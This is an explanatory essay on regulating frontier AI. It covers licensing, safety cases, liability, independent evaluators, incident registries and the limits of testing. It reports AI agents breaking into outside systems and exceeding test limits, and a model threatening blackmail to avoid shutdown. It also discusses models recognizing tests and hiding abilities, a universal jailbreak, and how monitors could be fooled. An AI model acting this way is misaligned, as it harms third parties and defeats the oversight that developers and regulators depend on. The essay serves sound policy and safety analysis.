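A licensing law would forbid anyone to train or release a frontier model without official permission. Its main effect is to shift the burden of proof from the regulator to developers. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 proposed systems and finds 60 safe and 5 dangerous but can't tell about the other 35. Then 95 go ahead if the regulator has to prove danger, but only 60 if developers have to prove safety. If one in seven of the unclear systems is dangerous, the licensing rule stops five additional dangerous systems and also holds up 30 harmless ones. That would be a poor tradeoff for kitchen appliances, but it looks much better when the danger is extinction, because extinction is permanent and a developer who is refused can apply again with better evidence.

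Requiring a licence only for release would miss dangers that arise during testing. In the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems while being tested. To cover such cases, developers would need a licence before training a model, or at least before giving it tools and network access. Even then, licensing would not cap the total risk without an overall limit, as the example of the strict state showed.

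Critics also fear that licensing would protect the largest companies. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023, some suspected he wanted to burden smaller competitors. A threshold as high as California's would spare most small companies, but established developers could still influence the tests newcomers must pass. The regulator would also need expertise that is scarce outside the industry. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that Washington is well placed because it has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate. These resources would help most with weapons, and less with judging whether a model is hiding its intentions.

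### Safety cases

A licensing authority has to decide what counts as proof of safety. One option is a safety case, which argues for a specific claim, such as that a model will not escape its controls during internal use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might use. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, the controls around it may be strong enough to stop it, it may be trustworthy even though it could do harm, or other trusted AI systems may judge it safe. Developers have mostly relied on inability, which testers can check fairly directly. As models become more capable, that argument fails, and the other three are much harder to prove.

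Britain has long used this method. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators to have a safety case accepted for every offshore installation before operating it. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the operator, who knows the installation best, to look for its particular dangers, and it lets outsiders challenge the reasoning step by step.

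Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, when they should have tested that assumption. An AI company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to do the same. A regulator could counter this by paying a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous, and by publishing as much of both arguments as security allows.

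In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before training continues. Waiting until release could be too late, because a capable model might deceive its testers or escape before anyone decides whether to release it. Under such a rule, developers would train a model in stages and argue at the end of each that the next is safe. They would have to predict abilities the model doesn't yet have, so the case would need a margin for surprises, though shorter stages would leave less to predict.

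The Code of Practice already contains a milder version of this rule for model releases, which requires signatories to send the AI Office a report justifying their conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable. Under either rule, someone still has to set a risk threshold. Without one, the developer and the regulator could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to proceed.

### Liability and insurance

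Liability leaves decisions to developers but makes them pay for the harm they cause. This works well for moderate harms. If a precaution costs $1 million and prevents an expected $2 million in damages, a company that would have to pay those damages will take the precaution without a regulator stepping in.

Liability gives a company less incentive to take precautions once the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. For example, a company worth $500 billion might be able to spend $1 billion to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $10 billion, so the precaution is worth ten times its cost. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million, and if it thinks only of money it will not take the precaution. If the same accident would kill everyone, the expected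 damages fall to zero because no one would be left to sue.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a repair in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can't award damages after extinction, but they can award them after near misses, meaning smaller accidents that show the developer was running a risk of something far worse. Weil would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation to cover the risk that did not materialize. If a system has a probability p of causing extinction and a probability q of causing a near miss, and extinction would do harm H, the extra damages for each near miss should be

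D = H × p/q.

On average, the developer then pays q × D = p × H, which is exactly the expected harm from extinction.

The amounts soon become too large to collect. With eight billion people at $10 million each, H is $80 quadrillion. If a system has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, D is $8 trillion, 16 times what the company in the example is worth. The company could pay the full amount only if near misses were at least 160,000 times as likely as extinction. Still, a 1 per cent chance of losing its full value is an expected loss of $5 billion, which gives the company a much stronger reason to take care than an expected loss of zero.

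American law would also have to change. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If an AI agent did $10 million of damage by breaking into another company, a court could probably add no more than $90 million in punitive damages, however close the agent had come to causing something worse. A jury would also have to estimate p, about which experts disagree by a factor of hundreds. Larger damages for near misses would give developers more reason to hide such incidents, so the scheme needs strict reporting rules.

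Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the problem. A company would have to pay premiums now, even if it could never pay the eventual damages, and insurers could encourage care by charging careful developers less. In the American nuclear industry, each reactor's operator buys $500 million of cover, and after a large accident all operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, they all have reason to watch one another, and a similar fund could give AI companies the same incentive. But an insurer ignores losses above the maximum it must pay, and it would pay nothing after extinction. Punitive damages for near misses would give insurers a reason to care about extinction risk, but California and New York do not allow insurance against punitive damages.

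California's SB 813 nearly weakened AI developers' liability. In its first AI version, certification by an approved private body would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft changed this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. As enacted, the law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. A complete defence would have encouraged developers to seek audits, but it would also have let them stop looking for dangers once they were certified.

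### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative to most of these restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. New methods may appear quickly, but hospitals, banks and armies take years or decades to rely on them, because mistakes there can be serious and people have to redesign their work, and this delay leaves time to notice problems. They think a system that took its instructions disastrously literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

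They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that restricting who can build powerful models would be hard to sustain. Training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper every year, so governments would have to control more and more people, and a single leak would undo the effort. They also argue that restriction would make society more fragile, because if a few companies hold all the capable models, a flaw in one affects everyone and defenders elsewhere get little practice. They would put defences where attacks arrive. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but a mail filter can block the malicious link. They do support the reporting duties and whistleblower protections in the table, which help people learn how large the risks are.

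Resilience can reduce extinction risk as effectively as control over AI development. In the earlier example of a chain of four events, using protected food stores and shelters to halve the chance that nobody survives would halve the total risk, as would halving the chance that operators lose control. Society should fund whichever reduction is cheaper. Unlike training licences, food stores would also help after a nuclear war or a volcanic winter.

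The comparison becomes less favourable if the danger is an AI system with unwanted goals. Unlike an earthquake, such a system might target the weakest defences, including the shelters, so the later steps in the chain could all fail together. Resilience also helps little against a gradual loss of human influence, because there is no single event to recover from. The slow spread of AI through the economy does not protect against what happens inside AI companies, which can use a new model on the day they finish training it.

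The break-ins of 2026 give each side some support. No one died, and governments had time to respond. Many of the most useful responses were the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. PYMNTS reports that bank regulators began acting on the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks months before the White House announced its Accord, and that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to show how they would defend themselves. But some of the organizations the models attacked never noticed, so they lacked the resilience this approach depends on. The harm also came from testing, which is when cautious companies are supposed to discover such problems, before anyone outside is exposed to them.

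The banks also have to pay for their own defenses against systems that other companies built and profit from. A liability rule could make the developers pay part of that cost, which would give them a reason to prevent future break-ins.

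## Institutions that monitor the risk

A court can make a developer pay for a break-in only if somebody notices it and traces it to the developer's AI agents. Licences, safety cases and limits on risk depend on the same kind of information. A government that wanted to keep extinction risk within a limit would need monitors to do five things:

1. Detect dangerous capabilities, by testing whether a model could, for example, help design a pathogen or evade its operators' control.
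2. Measure safeguards, by trying to get past the protections a developer relies on.
3. Collect incidents, including failures that did no harm.
4. Assess the science, so that officials know which findings are solid.
5. Judge the total risk from all developers together, and publish that judgement.

| Task | Who does it in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detect dangerous capabilities | British and American government institutes, private evaluators, developers | Outside the European Union, testers mostly need the developer's consent |
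| Measure safeguards | The same bodies | Testers often lack time to check the final version |
| Collect incidents | The EU's AI Office and California, with New York to follow in 2027 | No international record |
| Assess the science | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | Little access to developers' unpublished evidence |
| Judge the total risk | The US government, once a decade | No regular estimate |

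### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain set up its AI Security Institute after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. The institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, usually before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the institute's access depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It has no regulatory powers, so its influence comes from its funding and expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several 2026 models list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American one found.

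Even skilled testers need enough time. When the institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

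The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has a similar job. In May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do without them. But neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on the results. The centre receives $10 million a year. A bill in the House of Representatives would double that, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

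The American centre is also poorly protected from political pressure. In April the White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The next director resigned within months. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who say the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people hope this arrangement will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Voters can't use unpublished findings to judge whether the government is accepting too much risk, though the findings can still inform officials.

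### The American block on British testing

Events in September 2026 showed that Britain could easily lose access to American models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting the institute test it, and told the institute that no organization outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says Politico reported later that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request.

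The administration had reversed its policy by October 11. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test leading models before release. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so the practical damage may have been small. But unlike the EU's AI Office, Britain has no legal right to evaluate models, and Narayan would not promise that access would last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

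### Private evaluators

The non-profit METR does much of the most detailed outside monitoring. It tests models before release, reviews companies' risk reports and tries to defeat the systems that companies use to watch their own agents. According to METR's *Featured Research*, developers give it access to their models and free use of them, but do not pay it for evaluations. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, several times the American centre's yearly budget.

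METR has shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research, and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

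However, what evaluators can find depends on their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means. Access also creates a security risk, because evaluators that hold valuable secrets become targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

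### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR, while OpenAI has made a narrower arrangement.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 15 six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio,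 a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares this arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors. Another problem is that Anthropic has commercial ties to Faculty, another evaluator it chose. It will pay Faculty for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, the consulting firm that Faculty is part of. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties.

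OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says their access falls well short of an employee's.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI's approval needed for many staff conversations |
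| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thinks conversations with employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots." Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.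 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such evaluations, and that it expects to deepen them. It also says the agreements support its promise of outside assessment under the White House Accord. But employees may be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, two of whom believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

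### Scientific panels and the Act of 2022

Two international bodies assess the science rather than individual models. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and the British government provides the secretariat. The report summarizes research but does not recommend policies. It describes experts' disagreement about loss of control but does not give a probability.

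The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. They are to publish a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. Their mandate excludes military AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* compares the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But unlike climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere independently of the oil industry, AI researchers need a developer's help to study an unreleased model, and neither of the two AI bodies can compel that help.

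The United States has gone further in one respect by requiring its government to assess existential risk. As ProPublica's *S.4488* (2022) records, senators first proposed a committee of agencies under the president. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed that December, instead requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years.

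The two agencies asked a research centre that RAND runs for the department to do the assessment. RAND (2024) examined AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It found that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, though the risks from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets should stay constant. Assessing these hazards together helps a government decide where precautions are most needed. A legal duty to assess them also makes it harder for a new administration to drop the subject.

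But a report every ten years is less useful for AI than for volcanoes, because AI changes faster. RAND published its assessment before developers had released any of the models involved in the 2026 incidents, and the next is not due until the 2030s. Congress could require a yearly update on AI alone, with a range for the probability of extinction and an explanation of any change. Even if the range were wide, changes from year to year would show whether officials thought the danger was growing.

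The closest private equivalent, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers much less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. It did not try to estimate the total probability of extinction, which would also have to include misuse, gradual loss of human influence and AI from developers that did not take part.

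### Who noticed the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face gave the first public warning when it disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded only four days later, on July 20, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on July 21.

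Outside investigators came later still. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt found that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If monitors need AI agents to keep up with the systems they monitor, they also need to know how often those agents are wrong.

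The breach of an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to files there in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it that month. A government that has to wait this long can't quickly warn other agencies or check whether they have the same weakness.

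Other cases suggest that developers overlook much of what their models do. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, and this became public in October. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation that no court has tested yet, and there is no public record to check it against.

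### An international registry of incidents

On October 13 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks. They want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, and the registry would eventually be public. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compares the proposed body to independent air-accident investigators, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*.

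CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports two contrary views. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act's reporting duty doesn't guarantee that a government outside Europe will hear about an incident on its own territory. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the call, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, not to an existential danger. He may be right, but that is hardly an argument against a registry, since many air accidents also come from engineering failures and investigators prevent others by recording them.

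A registry could have shortened Australia's wait if OpenAI knew about the breach and had a deadline for reporting it, but it would not have made OpenAI notice the Hugging Face attack sooner. If the deadline started only when a developer discovered an incident, a company that never searched its records could miss incidents without breaking the rule. Developers therefore need a duty to look for incidents as well as to report them.

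The registry should also accept reports from victims and outside testers, because comparing separate sources can show roughly how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose developers report 60 incidents in a year, victims report 30, and 15 appear on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that victims reported. If they also reported half of all incidents, the true total is about 120, and 45 are on neither list. This estimate assumes that the two groups report incidents independently. If both tend to report the same conspicuous cases, the true total is higher.

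Incident counts also need to be compared with how much agents are used. If agents cause 10 incidents in a million hours of work one year and 20 in 10 million hours the next, the number of incidents doubles but the rate falls by 80 per cent. Both the number and the rate matter for a limit on total risk. The proposed registry concentrates on security incidents, so it would provide little information about the slow transfer of decisions from people to AI.

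The US government's position on whether AI companies must report incidents is unsettled. In October its new AI task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force named no penalty and no way to check compliance. A week later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force has until early February 2027 to make its recommendations.

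### What tests can miss

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't easily show that the model lacks one. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, given the model too little time or failed to supply a tool that criminals would use. Tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent completes 300 test runs without trying to escape, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would try in fewer than about 1 in 100 runs. Over a million runs of ordinary use, that would still allow up to about 10,000 attempts.

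Suppose that 10 per cent of models are dangerous and that one test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test, but a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test, or deliberately hide an ability. If half of the dangerous models recognize every test and behave well, and the test catches 80 per cent of the rest, the chance after one pass is about 6 per cent. More tests of the same kind can't bring it below about 5 per cent, because they catch only the models that don't recognize them.

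Monitors have some ways to check whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. They can read the reasoning that many models write before answering. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as a way to spot deliberate underperformance. It works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Monitors can also examine records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but a capable agent might tamper with those records.

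Tests can also exaggerate the danger. In July 2025 the British institute found that many tests for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Many news reports did not explain that the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to produce blackmail. The researchers argue that such experiments show what a model can do under pressure, even if they don't show how often it would do so.

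A well-controlled test that reveals a dangerous ability is a much stronger reason to stop than a passed test is to proceed. Regulators can allow for this by setting capability thresholds well below the level they consider dangerous, and by requiring precautions that work even if the testers were wrong. One such precaution is disconnecting a model from outside networks during testing, which Walsh thinks could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

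## Changing the rules as evidence changes

Because tests miss some dangers and exaggerate others, a regulator that relies on them will set some of its thresholds wrongly. Adaptive regulation plans for such mistakes. The legislature or regulator decides in advance when and how it will reconsider a rule, using four devices:

- Planned reviews. The regulator re-examines the rule on fixed dates, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
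- Triggers. A specified observation obliges someone to act without waiting for the next review.
- Expiry dates. The rule lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- Restart conditions. An order that stops an activity also states what evidence would let it resume.

If nobody acts, a limit with an expiry date lapses, while a halt with restart conditions continues. Expiry dates therefore suit rules that may outlive their purpose, such as a reporting form, and restart conditions suit halts on dangerous work. For a limit on extinction risk, a legislature could require a vote every two years but keep the old limit in force until the vote takes place.

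### If–then commitments

Several AI companies have written triggers into their own policies as "if–then" commitments, which require the developer to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain ability. Anthropic (2026) says it built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this principle in September 2023. For example, if a model could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company should add stricter protections against misuse and theft. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach that point can still agree on what to do if it does.

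A trigger needs an observable condition, someone who must act, a deadline and a consequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule with all four. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because an unresolved alarm leads to a pause, nobody can keep a model running by prolonging the investigation.

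In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says he believes that companies can build AI safely and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what observation would change this belief and sets no deadline, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's leaders have changed their minds.

The hardest part of tying rules to evidence is usually specifying which observations should change them. Anthropic found its own thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

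OpenAI ran into a similar problem in late November, when it proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. It wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. A public trigger would work better with tests that a government institute can run itself, and with a rule that an unclear result counts as an alarm.

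### How many alarms are real?

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of safe models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15 per cent.

A developer might conclude that such alarms aren't worth acting on. Whether this is right depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of pausing a model and M the harm a dangerous model would do if nobody paused it. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, a pause is worthwhile when

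p × M > C.

If a model has a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, M has to be only about 6.5 times C to justify waiting. A model that passes the test still has a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If M is more than about 940 times C, even that risk is too high, and every model should wait for a better test.

The harm done by missed dangers and by false alarms should also determine the cutoff. Most tests produce a score, and the regulator chooses the score at which to flag a model. A more sensitive cutoff might, for example, catch 99 per cent of dangerous models but also flag 20 per cent of safe ones.

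| Per 10,000 models | Original cutoff | More sensitive cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Safe models flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 1,980 of 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 5% |

The more sensitive cutoff catches nine additional dangerous models and holds up 1,485 additional safe ones, or 165 for each dangerous one. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous model costs more than about 165 times as much as a needless pause. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion and a dangerous model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm from missing that model is $800 billion, or 800 times the cost of the pause. The regulator should therefore choose the more sensitive cutoff, even though 19 in 20 alarms would be false.

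A company worth $500 billion can lose at most that much before going bankrupt, so its expected loss from the same model is only $5 million. If it cared only about money, it wouldn't spend $1 billion on a pause even for a model it knew to be dangerous. This is a strong reason not to let developers choose the cutoff.

Frequent false alarms do harm beyond the pauses themselves, because people learn to ignore alarms. Suppose every model flagged at the original cutoff takes a second, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first's. Then 81 dangerous models and about 25 safe ones fail again, so roughly three in four of the remaining alarms are real. A regulator could order a short pause after one alarm and a long one after two, but nine of the dangerous models flagged by the first test would pass the second. OpenAI's monitoring works in similar stages. Simple detectors check everything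 a model writes, and automated investigators that need more computing power examine what the detectors flag. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

### How quickly rules can change

The length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, it would become about 23 times longer in 18 months. If a new duty took effect 18 months after a law was signed, and the best systems could do a day's work at the signing, they could do about a month's work when the duty began. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more danger, and the pace may change, but legislators can't assume that tests chosen at the signing will still suit the models on the market when the duty begins.

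Companies change their own rules much faster. According to its policy page, Anthropic put four versions of its scaling policy into effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. But companies can loosen their rules within weeks, just as they can tighten them.

A legislature could let the rules change fairly quickly without leaving them to the companies by setting the limit on extinction risk itself and having a regulator update the tests and capability thresholds. The regulator could tighten a threshold immediately, but would have to publish its reasons and wait, perhaps 90 days, before loosening one. Loosening calls for more caution because a mistake may do permanent harm rather than just delay a product.

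### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, yet he opposes most attempts to regulate it now. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency". Companies and agencies adapt to early rules, which then become hard to change even if they address the wrong problem.

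One of Ball's examples is AI that keeps learning while in use. Developers might do this by giving a model a very long record of its past work to consult, or by letting it change its internal parameters as it works. Ball thinks the two methods would need completely different rules. For instance, if a model's parameters changed every day, an official who approved it before release would know much less about it a month later.

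Open-source AI is another example. Ball suspects that models anyone can download would keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, so a rule that suppressed them could do great harm. He admits that open-source AI might also turn out to be terrible, and sees this uncertainty as a reason to wait. He also expects interest groups to capture any central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs.

Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats with technical remedies, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He also makes exceptions for transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which would help in almost any future. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, because the abilities of new "reasoning" models had impressed him.

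The main reply is that a legislature can repeal a bad rule, with some difficulty, but nobody can correct an error that leads to extinction. Waiting makes sense only if the danger becomes recognizable early enough for a legislature to prevent irreparable harm. A government that waited for a clear danger and then needed 18 months to act would be far behind the systems it was trying to control. Ball himself thinks governments are better placed to deal with catastrophic risks than with others, so he and his critics disagree mainly about timing.

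An if–then law answers part of Ball's objection. A legislature could pass a rule now that requires a halt only if, for example, a model copies itself out of a government laboratory's test environment. If this never happened, the rule would cost developers almost nothing. An expiry date would also limit the damage from a badly designed rule, although whoever profits from the rule will lobby to renew it. Ball's objection remains strong for dangers whose early signs nobody can yet describe, because a legislature can't write a trigger for them.

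### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

In 2026, the two companies had to decide several times whether to keep to their own limits. Each time, the company judged the evidence itself and needed no outside approval to continue.

| Decision | What prompted it | What allowed work to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | Competition, unclear thresholds and a lack of regulation | No pause took place |
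| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and its largest run until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack and early test results for GPT-6 Astra | New security and monitoring requirements |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks, by August | Break-ins by its models during tests | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI names Astra Critical in cybersecurity and releases it, September | Tests and expert assessments | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient |
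| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days, September 20 | A model in training reached the internet | Repairs after OpenAI's own agents attacked its defences |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failure to meet its safety standards | Still held back in mid-November |
| Anthropic delays its next model from November to January | No particular incident | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

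Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if its models would reach the next capability level before it had adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 24, 2026 version removed this commitment. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the requirements of the highest levels alone. RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining those requirements so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. It now publishes goals it calls nonbinding and grades its own progress.

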